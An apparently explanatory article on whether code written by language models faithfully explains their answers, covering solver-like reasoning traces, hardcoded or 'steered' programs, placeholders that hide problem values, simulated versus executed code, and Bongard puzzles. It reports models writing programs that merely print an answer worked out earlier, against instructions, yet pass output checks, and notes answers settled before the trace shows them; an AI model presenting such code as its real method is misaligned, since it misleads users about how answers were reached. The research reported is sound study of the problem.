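Whether a program runs can also depend on which software versions are installed. GlucoAgent fixes the versions of Python (3.9.25) and its main libraries. A program that uses Python's `match` statement stops with a syntax error there, because Python introduced `match` in version 3.10. A program that uses `np.NaN` for a missing number would run in GlucoAgent, which uses version 1.26.4 of the numerical library NumPy, but would crash on a computer with NumPy 2, which doesn't accept that name.

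Other differences change the result without causing an error. Python can store the items of a set in a different order each time it starts, so a program that picks the first item may return "rent" on one run and "debt" on the next. Sun and colleagues fix the random seed that determines this order and restrict the numerical libraries to a single thread. A published program explanation is easier to verify if such settings accompany the code, because without them the same code may give different results.

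The programming language also affects whether a program runs. The method in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* did poorly on StrategyQA, where syntax errors were common. A summary hosted by DebugML attributes the poor results mainly to the scarcity of Datalog in Codex's training data. A Datalog program may therefore fail because the notation is unfamiliar to the model rather than because the model reasoned badly about the question.

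Munin gives each piece of code one of three labels to show how far it has been checked. "Executed" means Python code ran in the sandbox. "Compiled" means C++ code passed a compiler's checks, including one for incompatible data types, but didn't run. "Linted" means software checked R code for common mistakes without running it. Fischer and colleagues point out that the last two checks are of very little use for charts, since a script that plots the wrong column can easily pass them. If the code runs, a person can at least look at the chart.

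Even a result labelled "executed" can be wrong. Fischer and colleagues warn that a script can run without errors and still use the wrong variable, apply the wrong formula or misread a unit. If the bank's program received yearly income but monthly debt payments, it would still run for the applicant who earns 2,400 euros a month. It would calculate that her debts take up about 4% of her income instead of 46%, and approve the loan.

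## When the model solves the problem before writing the program

If a model has already worked out the answer in its reasoning trace, the program only has to print it. For a problem that asks how many dozen eggs Claire eats, the program could be just `print(7)`. The answer would still follow from the code, as the method in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* guarantees, but the code wouldn't show how the model got seven.

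Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often this happens. They call text in a trace solver-like if the model is doing the solver's job there, which means assigning, testing or ruling out values in a particular problem. Restating the problem and designing the code don't count. Interpreting an ambiguous condition counts only if the model picks an interpretation by solving the problem under each one.

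Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had already found signs of this behaviour in a smaller study, *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They labelled 160 traces by hand and found that fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's and fewer than three-quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about code. Some of the resulting programs just contained a finished plan. One of these, for a 16-day trip to Lyon, Bucharest and Porto, began by storing the number of days in each city, which made it look as though the program would compute the plan.

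### Stating the problem or searching for the answer

Amonkar and colleagues illustrate their categories with a seating puzzle. Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann somewhere to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Two seatings work. Ann takes chair 1 in both, and Bob and Cy can take chairs 2 and 3 in either order.

An imperative program lists the steps for finding a solution. Here is one in Python:

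```python
from itertools import permutations

for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

It goes through the six possible seatings in a fixed order and prints the first that satisfies both conditions, which is `1 2 3`.

A declarative program states what a solution must satisfy and leaves the search to a solver. This one uses a solver called Z3:

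```python
from z3 import Ints, Solver, Distinct

ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")
s = Solver()
s.add(Distinct(ann, bob, cy), ann < bob, cy != 1)
for chair in (ann, bob, cy):
    s.add(chair >= 1, chair <= 3)
s.check()
print(s.model())
```

Nothing here specifies which seating Z3 tries first, so it could print either solution. *SatLM* (2023) is an early example of this approach. Its language model writes conditions in Python syntax, with the original English in comments, and a solver finds the answer.

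Language models don't always write declarative programs without being shown how. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) used both Python and Prolog, a language designed for declarative programs. When the prompt only asked for code in either language, the model tended to write it imperatively, so the experimenters added a declarative example to the prompt.

### Four kinds of program

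Suppose a model solves the seating puzzle in its trace. Bob can't have chair 1 because Ann sits to his left, and Cy can't have it either, so it must be Ann's. The model then assigns chair 3 to Bob and chair 2 to Cy. The program it writes next can reuse all, some or none of this answer.

A hardcoded program prints the answer without computing it:

```python
print(1, 3, 2)
```

A partly fixed program computes an answer but takes some decisions from the trace. Here it takes Ann's chair:

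```python
ann = 1
for bob, cy in permutations([2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

A steered program searches over every seating, but the model has arranged the search so that the program returns the trace's answer. Changing `[1, 2, 3]` to `[1, 3, 2]` in the imperative program would do this, because the program would then first try Ann in 1, Bob in 3 and Cy in 2.

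A program is independent if it searches under all the conditions without using the trace's answer. The original imperative program and the Z3 program are both independent, so any solving in the trace before them was unnecessary.

The differences matter most when the trace is wrong. Suppose it overlooks the condition on Cy and concludes that Ann has chair 2, Bob has 3 and Cy has 1:

| Program | Output after the correct trace | Output after the wrong trace |
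|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | `1 3 2` | `2 3 1`, which breaks the condition on Cy |
| Partly fixed | `1 2 3` | nothing, because no valid seating has Ann in chair 2 |
| Steered | `1 3 2` | `1 2 3` |
| Independent | `1 2 3` | `1 2 3` |

The steered program tries the wrong seating first, rejects it because the code still checks Cy's chair, and then finds a valid seating.

A model sometimes has good reason to decide part of the answer before writing the program. Some planning languages can't express certain numerical conditions, so the model has to work out their consequences first.

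### Labelling 2,000 attempts

Amonkar and colleagues used 100 problems from each of four datasets:

- Calendar Scheduling asks for a meeting time that suits everyone.
- Meeting Planning asks for a route through a city that meets as many friends as possible, given travel times and when each friend is free.
- ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles about, for example, which person lives in which house.
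- BlocksWorld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.

The imperative language was Python with only its standard library. The declarative language was Z3 for the first three datasets and PDDL, a language for planning problems, for BlocksWorld. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B attempted every problem in both languages, for 1,600 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash added 400 attempts, using one language per dataset. The company changed the model behind its online service during the study, so Amonkar and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V4-Flash's runs in the other languages.

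The Python and Z3 prompts already told each model to write a program that solves the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose", so any solving in those traces went against the instructions.

The traces were too long to label by hand, so Amonkar and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, mark each paragraph as solver-like or not, extract any answer the trace reached, and sort the programs into the four kinds. Ordinary scripts then checked whether the trace's answer was correct and whether it matched the program's output.

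Gemma's paragraph labels matched those of a human annotator, who hadn't seen them, in 103 of 110 cases. The evidence for its program labels is weaker. They matched a human's labels in 38 of 40 cases, but that person had seen Gemma's reasons. They also matched a second language model's labels in 19 of 20 cases.

### Most programs find the answer again

Solver-like text appeared in 85% of traces and made up 24% of reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates one at a time. In 77% of traces, it included a complete answer. DeepSeek used an average of 6,123 tokens per trace on solving. On Meeting Planning, the average across the models rose from 3,873 tokens for the third of problems with the fewest friends to 10,971 for the third with the most. Yet a main reason for using a solver is to avoid having the model do this growing search itself.

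Most of this effort was redundant. Of the 1,791 programs that ran and returned an output, 1,628 (91%) were independent. In one example, GPT-OSS had to schedule a half-hour meeting for Emily, Melissa and Frank, who didn't want to meet after 9:30. In its trace, it compared their calendars and found that only 9:00 to 9:30 was possible. Its program then checked possible start times in order against all three calendars and stopped at the first one, 9:00, because it worked.

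The solution found in the trace may have influenced how even this program states the problem. The trace left open whether Frank's preference limited when the meeting started or when it ended. After writing that it had already found a unique solution, GPT-OSS made the program require an end by 9:30 "to be safe". The choice made no difference here, because Melissa was busy from 9:30 and only one slot worked under either interpretation. But Gemma's labels may miss such subtle influence.

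Solving the problem first had no clear effect on accuracy. When Amonkar and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, accuracy was 0.7 points higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the solver-like share of the trace (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.2). However, 25% of programs crashed when the trace contained no solving, compared with 12% when it contained some. Working through a problem first may therefore help a model write code that runs.

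#### Why Python drew more solving

Models did more of the solving themselves when they wrote Python. The solver-like share of the trace was higher in Python than in Z3 by 20 points on Meeting Planning, 6 on Calendar Scheduling, and 3 on ZebraLogic. The gap was largest on Meeting Planning because a Python program has to search through possible orders for visiting friends, which is hard to program, while Z3 does that search automatically. On BlocksWorld, the gap between Python and PDDL was 16 points, but the language may not account for all of it because the PDDL prompt included a file describing the starting position and the goal.

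Declarative code produced answers for fewer problems. For Meeting Planning, 71 of Qwen's 100 Z3 programs returned no output, and Qwen often called Z3 functions that don't exist. A user who switches to Z3 so that the program does more of the solving may get a program that doesn't run.

### When the program inherits the answer

The other 163 programs, 9% of those that ran, took at least part of their answer from the trace. Of these, 47 were hardcoded, 88 were partly fixed and 28 were steered. They were concentrated in a few settings. GPT-OSS wrote all 47 hardcoded programs, 40 of them in Python for Meeting Planning. In that setting, 51 of its 93 programs that ran were either hardcoded or partly fixed, so the overall figure of 9% understates the problem for someone who uses that model for that task.

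In one of these 40 cases, GPT-OSS had to plan a visit to a friend, Robert, in San Francisco. In its trace, it worked out that the traveller should leave Nob Hill at 10:58, reach the Presidio 17 minutes later and meet Robert from 11:15 to 1:15. The program only printed those steps, already written as finished sentences. It counted as correct because the plan was valid.

Programs that inherited a wrong answer usually failed:

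| Program | Cases where the trace's answer was wrong | Programs that were still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 19 | 0 |
| Partly fixed | 13 | 1 |
| Steered | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | 84 | 27 (32%) |

Independent programs corrected about a third of the traces' mistakes, but 37 of the 84 printed the same wrong answer as the trace. A program can repeat a mistake without copying it from the trace if the model misunderstood the problem. For example, if a model reverses the first condition of the seating puzzle and puts Ann to the right of Bob, every solution has Bob in chair 1, whether the trace or the program finds it. In the 2025 study, Amonkar and colleagues looked at errors in programs that ran and found that most came from wrongly stated conditions, such as a start time treated as an end time. Agreement between a trace and an independent program is therefore only weak evidence that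 the answer is right.

When the trace's answer was correct, all four kinds of program were correct at least 93% of the time. All 26 hardcoded programs in this group passed, so checking only the output could not have distinguished them from programs that searched.

Stricter checks on the output can miss the problem too. The method in *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) discards a program if the solver finds no answer or more than one, since either result suggests a bad translation of a problem that has a single solution. A program that only asserts one answer would pass this check.

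#### What each kind of program explains

On balance, these results favour answer-producing programs. In about nine cases out of ten, the code found the answer by searching under the conditions written in it, whatever the model had written beforehand. A reader of such a program can see what the answer depends on and change a condition to see what happens.

But the user can't tell from a successful run which kind of program she has. If she reads the code, she can easily recognise a hardcoded program, but it doesn't explain how the model found the answer. Only the trace describes that, so she has to rely on prose again. To spot a partly fixed program, she has to compare the code with the original problem and notice, for instance, that nothing in the puzzle directly assigns chair 1 to Ann.

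Steering may be impossible to detect from the code, since `[1, 3, 2]` could be an arbitrary order. It does little harm to accuracy because the program still checks every condition, but it leaves a gap in the explanation when a problem has several solutions. The steered seating program shows why its answer is valid, but not why it puts Bob rather than Cy in chair 3. The model had already chosen that seating in its trace.

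### Hiding the values until the program runs

To prevent a model from doing most of the solving before it writes the program, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and durations in a problem with placeholders. They gave the real values only to the program, when it ran, so the model couldn't use them to work out an answer.

In one example, the model had to schedule a meeting for `Person1` and `Person2` lasting `D1`, between `T3` and `T5`. `Person2` was busy from `T3` to `T2` and from `T4` to `T6`. The model didn't know that `Person2` was Nicole, that `T3` was 9:00 or that `D1` was 30 minutes. The numbering was random, so `T2` could be later than `T4`. The model could still describe the structure of the problem in code:

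```python
busy = {"Person2": [("T3", "T2"), ("T4", "T6")]}
duration = VALUES["D1"]
```

The table `VALUES` contained the real times and names, and the program used it to find and print an actual meeting time.

Amonkar and colleagues tried this with Qwen and GPT-OSS on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning. The average number of solver-like tokens per problem fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 5.9. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning in Python, the setting with most of the hardcoded programs, where accuracy went from 66% to 82%. Placeholders fixed 28 problems there, and in 13 of them the original program had taken its answer from the trace.

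As a side effect, GPT-OSS's traces became 31% shorter, while Qwen's became 54% longer. In the longest traces that Amonkar and colleagues read, the extra text was about making the program handle values hidden from the model, such as a meeting end time of midnight.

The bank could use the same method by giving a language model its lending policy and the names of the fields in an application, but not the applicant's income, debts or missed payments. The model then couldn't adjust a threshold in the program to suit a decision it had already made about her. The program would also work for the next applicant, so the bank could change an input and see how the decision changes.

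Placeholders help only where a problem's values can be separated from its structure. They wouldn't help a model decide whether a pear sinks, because the main task there is to supply the pear's density. They also don't prevent a model from stating a condition wrongly. Amonkar and colleagues didn't try placeholders on ZebraLogic or BlocksWorld.

### Why warnings do less

Amonkar and colleagues also tried adding two versions of a warning to the prompt. One told the models not to work out the answer in the trace and then write a program that just prints it. The other told them not to do any arithmetic with the problem's values before writing code. Both included a short word problem about hourly pay, with a good and a bad response.

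Each warning reduced the solver-like share of the trace from 20% to between 14% and 15%, without a measurable change in accuracy. On the problems where Amonkar and colleagues also tested placeholders, the warnings cut solver-like tokens by 32% and 18%, while placeholders cut them by 97%. Nearly all the traces in which solving disappeared came from GPT-OSS. DeepSeek and Qwen still did some solving in almost as many traces as before.

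The warnings were much better at removing the most obvious form of inheritance. GPT-OSS's 40 hardcoded programs for Meeting Planning fell to none with the first warning and one with the second. But its partly fixed programs rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell only to 7 with the second. Some programs now calculated the times but still visited the friends in an order copied from the trace. A user who checked only for printed answers would have thought the first warning had solved the problem.

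A model warned not to solve the problem still has all the information it needs to do so. Amonkar and colleagues (2025) suggest that reasoning models solve problems in these traces because their training rewards reasoning towards a solution rather than translating a problem into code. If so, a few sentences of warning in the prompt have to counteract a tendency learned in training, whereas placeholders keep the model from reaching the answer even if it tries.

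Putting five problems in one prompt also worked less well. It cut solver-like tokens per problem by 62%, but it shortened the rest of the reasoning by about as much, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

### What traces leave out

Amonkar and colleagues could not include Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini, because measuring solver-like text requires the complete trace. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, and a separate model writes the summary that users can request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describe summaries. The study could include GPT-OSS because anyone can download and run it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software can display its full trace. The 85% and 9% figures therefore come from three models with open traces, and the rates for the leading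 closed models could be higher or lower.

A complete trace can also leave things out. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. On multiple-choice questions that mostly tested recall, the classifiers could often identify the answer long before a language model reading only the trace could. On harder science questions, this mismatch almost disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 (from 0.417 to 0.012 on their scale) but only about halved for GPT-OSS-120B (from 0.435 to 0.227).

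GPT-OSS-120B is also one of the models in the seating-puzzle study. Even if its trace contains no solving, it may have settled on part of the answer before writing the program. This is probably less common on scheduling problems than on recall questions, because scheduling takes many steps, but a count of solver-like paragraphs can't rule it out.

Placeholders also protect against this hidden solving, since the real values never enter the network. They don't require access to the trace, so people could use them with closed models. No one has tested whether those models would keep their accuracy with placeholders.

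## Whether the gain comes from writing code or from running it

When a program gets a better answer than prose reasoning, two things have changed. The model has written its steps in code instead of ordinary language, and an interpreter has carried them out instead of the model. Lyu and colleagues showed that the second change matters when they took away the solver and accuracy fell, but most comparisons of programs with prose make both changes at once. A table with two rows and two columns keeps them apart:

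| | The language model carries out the steps | Something outside the model carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps in prose** | Chain-of-thought reasoning | A separate executor follows the written instructions |
| **Steps in code** | The model works out what its program would output | An interpreter runs the program |

The table separates the notation, which is all that changes down a column, from what carries out the computation, which is all that changes along a row. The distinction matters to anyone who reads the code as an explanation, because if code were simply a better notation for reasoning, an answer that came with code would deserve more trust even if nobody had run it.

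### The same program, simulated and run

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers three of the four cells. Suppose the problem is to multiply 48,271 by 6,093. In the first condition, the model reasons in prose and may not use code. In the second, it writes a program such as `print(48271 * 6093)` and then works out for itself what the program would print. In the third, Python runs that same program and prints 294,115,203.

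The 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, searching for text, finding routes through networks and planning under constraints. In each condition, six models attempted each of the 1,113 problems three times, for a total of 20,034 attempts. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral.

| Steps | Carried out by | Correct answers |
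|---|---|---|
| Prose | the model | 17.21% |
| Code | the model | 17.37% |
| Code | Python | 48.84% |

Executed code scored 31.6 points higher than prose, while code that the model simulated scored only 0.15 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61). For these models and tasks, almost all of the gain came from running the code, which added about 31 points on average (29.2 to 33.7). The multiplication example suggests a reason, since the line of code states exactly which calculation to do but doesn't make it any easier for the model.

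Tong and colleagues split the gain from running the code into two parts. Let $C$ be the event that the program's output is correct, $e$ the chance that the model gets the answer wrong when simulating such a program, and $r$ the chance that it gets the answer right when the program is wrong or fails. The gain is

$$P(C)\,e-P(\text{not }C)\,r=33.08\%-1.61\%=31.47\%.$$

The second term is small, so the model rarely used a bad program to reach the right answer. Even the 1.61% may overstate how often it did, because the model could have ignored the code and answered the question directly.

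When run in Python, 48.84% of the programs produced the right answer. In 33.08% of attempts, the model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer, so it misjudged the output of its own correct programs about two-thirds of the time. In those cases, a user would have received good code followed by an answer that contradicted it, and the code could not have been a faithful explanation of that answer.

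This comparison includes all 20,034 attempts and counts failed runs as wrong answers. Among the failures that Tong and colleagues classified, 70.4% were programs that ran and returned a wrong answer, 11.6% were runtime errors, 9.3% were syntax errors and 8.7% were timeouts. The mix varied between models, and timeouts made up 31.8% of Haiku's failures, so a longer time limit might have increased its gain from running code.

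### Which tasks produced the gain

The average hides large differences between tasks. Tong and colleagues grouped them by how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input:

| Tasks | Problems | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (fixed number of operations) | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Steps grow in proportion to the input | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
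| Steps grow with the square of the input | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard problems | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Ten other tasks | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, have no known method that is fast on every large case. They account for more than half of the overall gain, since $360/1{,}113\times53.0$ is about 17 of the 31 points. One reason may be that Python had access to PuLP, a library for optimisation problems. A program can describe the constraints in a few lines and call a solver, as the Z3 program for the seating puzzle did. To simulate that call, the model would have to do the search itself. Part of the gain on these problems may come from the solver's search rather than from Python executing steps the model wrote out.

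The bottom row includes sorting, which Python can do in one line, so its score of zero with executed code probably reflects how the experimenters posed or graded those tasks more than the models' ability. These tasks lower all three averages without favouring any condition.

Binary search is the only group where the notation seems to have helped more than running the code (6.2 points versus 4.3). With only 35 problems, the difference may be due to chance.

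Within tasks, accuracy also fell in both conditions where the model did the computation itself as numbers got longer or tables got larger, while executed code remained much more accurate. Each extra step gives the model another chance to make an error, and La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, had already found that a routine's computational complexity directly affects how well a model can simulate it.

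### Newer models and missing runs

The six models were not the strongest available in 2026, so Tong and colleagues also tested two frontier models and some that specialise in code, using a smaller set of 350 problems. The percentages they report for these models leave out attempts whose output their software could not parse. The right-hand half of this table counts those attempts as wrong:

| Model | Prose | Simulated | Executed | Prose, all 350 | Simulated, all 350 | Executed, all 350 |
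|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% | 49.7% | 33.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 56.0% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30.2% | 26.9% | 56.2% | 29.7% | 26.9% | 48.0% |

Executed code ranks first for all four models on the left, but for only two on the right. For Opus, the reported 77.5% covers 138 of the 350 attempts, and counting the other 212 as wrong gives 30.6%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much running code helps Opus, because the 138 may have been easier and the other 212 may have failed because of formatting rather than reasoning.

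Tong and colleagues conclude that their findings generally hold for frontier models. The evidence supports this for GPT-5.4, though running the code raised its score by only 9 to 13 points, much less than for the six older models. A stronger model can carry out more of the steps without running code.

Training can also improve simulation directly. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models on prose descriptions of real program runs, then rewarded them for predicting outputs correctly. The models could then check their own solutions by simulating them, which improved their coding. So the gap between the results of simulating code and running it partly reflects how a model was trained.

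### Whether prose contains something that code leaves out

If simulated code and prose score the same, it could be because they contain the same useful information. Tong and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of this idea. They assume that a prose explanation contains everything in the code plus extra variation in wording that has nothing to do with the answer. For a reader that combines the pieces of an explanation linearly, the expected squared error is then

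$$R=R_{\text{core}}+v^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U),$$

where $U$ is the irrelevant wording (a single number here, for simplicity) and $v$ is the weight that the reader puts on it. Both notations have the same $R_{\text{core}}$, and wording varies at least as much in prose, so code can never do worse. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. If prose sometimes includes a useful remark that the code lacks, the result no longer follows.

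Tong and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which a language model translated programs back into prose. Another call to the same model then answered the question with either the translated reasoning or the original prose reasoning in its prompt. They found no significant difference between the two. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower with the translations. It scored 32.7% with the question alone, 55.7% with original prose, and between 42.4% and 50.0% with translated prose, improving as the translator saw more example translations. Either the translator lost something, or the original prose contained something useful that the program didn't.

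*Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to think notation matters. It studied situations whose rules contradict what a model has learned about the world. When the rules were written in ordinary language, models kept applying familiar physics. Rules written as executable code helped models override those assumptions, after training on pairs of contradictory cases. The paper attributes the difference to ordinary words bringing their usual meanings into the rule. Notation may have made so little difference to Tong and colleagues' results because multiplying two numbers involves no such conflict.

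### Prose steps without the problem

The remaining cell of the table is hard to fill because no ordinary interpreter can run English. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) comes closest. A language model writes its explanation as a list of operations, leaving out intermediate results and the final answer. A separate executor then receives the list but not the problem. Within the executor, another language model interprets the steps, and calculation tools and rule-based checks carry them out. Yang calls this blind execution.

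For the question about how many dozen eggs Claire eats, the explanation might be:

> 1. Multiply 3 eggs per omelet by 7 omelets a week.
> 2. Multiply the weekly number by 4 weeks.
> 3. Divide the total by the 12 eggs in a dozen.

The executor would return 7 without any information about Claire. If the explanation left out the third step, the executor would return 84, and the omission would be obvious.

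Yang's main measure is execution consistency. Of the problems that the model originally answered correctly, it is the share for which the executor also reaches the correct answer:

$$\text{execution consistency}=\frac{\text{problems that both get right}}{\text{problems that the model got right}}.$$

In one test with 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several encyclopedia articles, the model got 64 right. The executor recovered 27 of those answers from the steps, so consistency was 42.2%.

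The table shows averages over four ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, with 200 problems from each dataset:

| Dataset | Task | Model's accuracy | Execution consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school math | 93.2% | 98.1% |
| MATH | competition math | 75.6% | 95.4% |
| CRUXEval | reasoning about short programs | 44.9% | 94.9% |
| MMLU | exam questions | 70.0% | 85.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | varied reasoning puzzles | 67.6% | 68.2% |
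| HotpotQA | facts from several articles | 24.0% | 38.5% |

Prose can evidently specify a calculation well enough for something else to carry it out, but how the model writes the prose also matters. On BIG-Bench Hard, a prompt that asks for a plan first gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary chain-of-thought prompting (70.0% compared with 71.5%), but much lower consistency (45.7% compared with 95.8%).

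Yang says the HotpotQA score is low because the steps can't contain the facts that the executor would need to look up. For example, a step might read "name the town where the film's director was born". The executor can't look up the town, because Yang designed it to exclude outside knowledge. The step can't name the town either, because the format forbids giving away the answer. The 38.5% score is therefore partly a result of the format, and is weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful.

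Giving the steps to calculation tools didn't improve accuracy. The executor solved 92.1% of GSM8K problems and 72.5% of MATH problems, slightly fewer than the model had. It corrected only 9.6% of the model's mistakes on GSM8K and 1.7% on MATH, averaged over the four prompts. If arithmetic errors had caused most of those mistakes, the tools should have fixed many more. The errors were probably in the steps themselves, and an executor can't correct those by following the steps accurately.

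### The correct answer or the model's own answer

Yang calls an explanation trustworthy if an independent executor can recover the correct answer from it without seeing the problem. Steps that solve the problem can meet this definition even if they don't explain what the model did.

In the problem about Martin's diets, the model subtracted 6.25 pounds from 8.75 and answered 2.5, but the correct answer was 15. An accurate list of the model's steps would include that subtraction, so the executor would also return 2.5. The explanation would then fail Yang's test because 2.5 is wrong, even though a user who wants to know why the model went wrong needs that list.

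The opposite error is possible too. Suppose the model lists all three steps for Claire's eggs but skips the last one when it answers, and gives 84. The executor follows the list and returns 7. The explanation passes, although it can't account for the 84 that the user received. Something similar happened with GPT-4.1 nano on BIG-Bench Hard. Of the 65 problems that the model had answered incorrectly, the executor got 16 right by following the model's steps.

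A test of faithfulness would compare the executor's output with the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. The two tests agree on problems the model got right, so execution consistency is still informative there. But on CRUXEval, with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model and the executor were both wrong on 52% of problems. Many of these may be cases where the steps faithfully describe the model's mistake, and Yang's categories can't separate them from cases where the steps led the executor to a different wrong answer.

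Even a perfect match would be limited evidence, because a textbook solution to Claire's problem would pass no matter how the model had found its answer. Hiding the problem makes it harder for the executor to bypass the explanation, which language-model readers can often do when they see the question. But the executor still relies on a language model to interpret the steps, and Yang acknowledges that the method is only as reliable as that model. In the main test, GPT-4o mini both wrote and interpreted the explanations, so it may have filled gaps that would have confused another reader.

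### Pictures that suit programs and pictures that suit prose

Math problems come with their numbers already written down, but in a Bongard problem the solver has to work out what to measure. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 of these puzzles, each with six pictures on the left that follow one rule and six on the right that don't.

*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* compared prose and programs on a task in which the model already had the correct rule. It saw five pictures from each side and had to sort one new picture from each. In the prose version, the model looked at the new picture and reasoned about it. In the program version, it wrote ten programs, and software adjusted any thresholds in them to fit the examples. The programs that sorted the examples best then voted on the new pictures, provided they had got at least 90% of the examples right.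 A combined version used programs when any of them reached 90% and prose otherwise. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Type of rule | Prose | Programs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 90.4% | 85.8% | 91.9% |
| Number | 87.8% | 75.6% | 83.3% |
| Size | 97.2% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| Sameness | 84.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Spatial relations | 74.4% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| All | 83.5% | 82.1% | 86.5% |

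The spatial and concept scores fit the paper's view that programs suit exact calculation and language suits high-level concepts. But prose also won on number and size, which both seem to involve calculation. According to the paper, prose won on number because counting often requires dividing each picture into different parts, which is hard to program. Any advantage for programs also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, prose did better on all five types of puzzle, probably because GPT-4o writes worse programs.

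Puzzle 11, which separates elongated shapes from compact ones, suits a program. People see the difference easily but would struggle to say exactly where it lies. A program can calculate how close each shape is to a circle and compare the result with a threshold:

```python
from math import pi

def classify(area, perimeter, threshold):
    circularity = 4 * pi * area / perimeter**2
    return "compact" if circularity > threshold else "elongated"
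```

This simplified version gives 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a rectangle four times as long as it is wide. The model supplies a range for the threshold, and the software searches it for the value that sorts the example pictures best, so the model doesn't have to guess the exact value.

Puzzle 19 is easier to describe in words than in code. Each shape has two wide parts joined by a narrow neck, which is horizontal on one side of the puzzle and vertical on the other. The word "neck" is enough for a person who sees the pictures. A program has to find the narrow part between two wider ones and measure its direction, in drawings that differ in every other respect.

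In a harder task, the model had to find the rule itself. Claude alone solved 44 of 99 puzzles, people solved 47 on average, and a system that proposed rules in prose and checked them with the combined method solved 51. The system solved puzzle 11, which Claude alone missed by proposing a rule about symmetry. On puzzle 19, Claude alone correctly described the direction of the connecting part, but the system chose a rambling rule about balanced sides that only one of the two human raters accepted.

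The seven extra puzzles may not all be due to the use of programs. The system also considered several candidate rules and was given example rules from other puzzles, while Claude alone gave one answer without those examples. Moving from prose to programs also changes both the notation and what carries out the steps, and the programs find shapes with image-processing software instead of the model's own vision.

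Separate evidence suggests that models have trouble carrying out rules. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) asked models to find the rule in each puzzle and, separately, to sort each picture when given the correct rule. OpenAI's o1 found the rule in 44 of the 100 puzzles. It also sorted all twelve pictures correctly and included the rule when it listed possible hypotheses in only 14 of those 44. Given a puzzle about the direction of spirals, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called almost every spiral clockwise.

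Sorting all twelve correctly is a strict test, since a model that sorts each picture correctly 95% of the time would manage it only 54% of the time ($0.95^{12}$). Still, Wüst and colleagues suggest that models may infer a likely rule from the whole set without applying it to each picture. A program that sorts the pictures has to apply its rule to each one.

### When running the code is worth it

Execution helps most when a model can write a correct program but can't reliably carry out the steps itself, as with long multiplication and searches through many combinations. Recent models gain less from execution on GSM8K, because they rarely get its simple arithmetic wrong. Execution helps little on HotpotQA, where the difficulty is in knowing the facts, or on puzzle 19, where it is hard to define a neck in code.

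*SolidCoder* (2026) found a similar pattern when models checked code they had written. Replacing simulated runs with real ones raised the share of programming problems solved on the CodeContests benchmark by 3.0 to 4.3 points across three models, and on APPS by 0.7 to 3.4 points. The paper suggests that CodeContests problems are complicated enough to make simulation unreliable but easy enough for the models to fix the errors that a real run reveals.

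Many tasks need both judgment and calculation. *Chain of Code*, which lets a language model simulate the lines that Python can't run, reports that its results depended on both the interpreter and the simulation. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, standard models that alternated between prose and running code matched or beat related models trained to reason at length, on tasks from mathematics to creative writing. A model can make a judgment in prose and use code only for the calculation that follows from it.

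The accuracy gained by running code will probably keep shrinking on problems of a fixed size as models get better at simulating execution. Running the code will still matter for explanation, because a reader who has only the code and the model's answer can't tell whether the code produces that answer without running it or working through it by hand.

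## Python programs that stand in for attention heads

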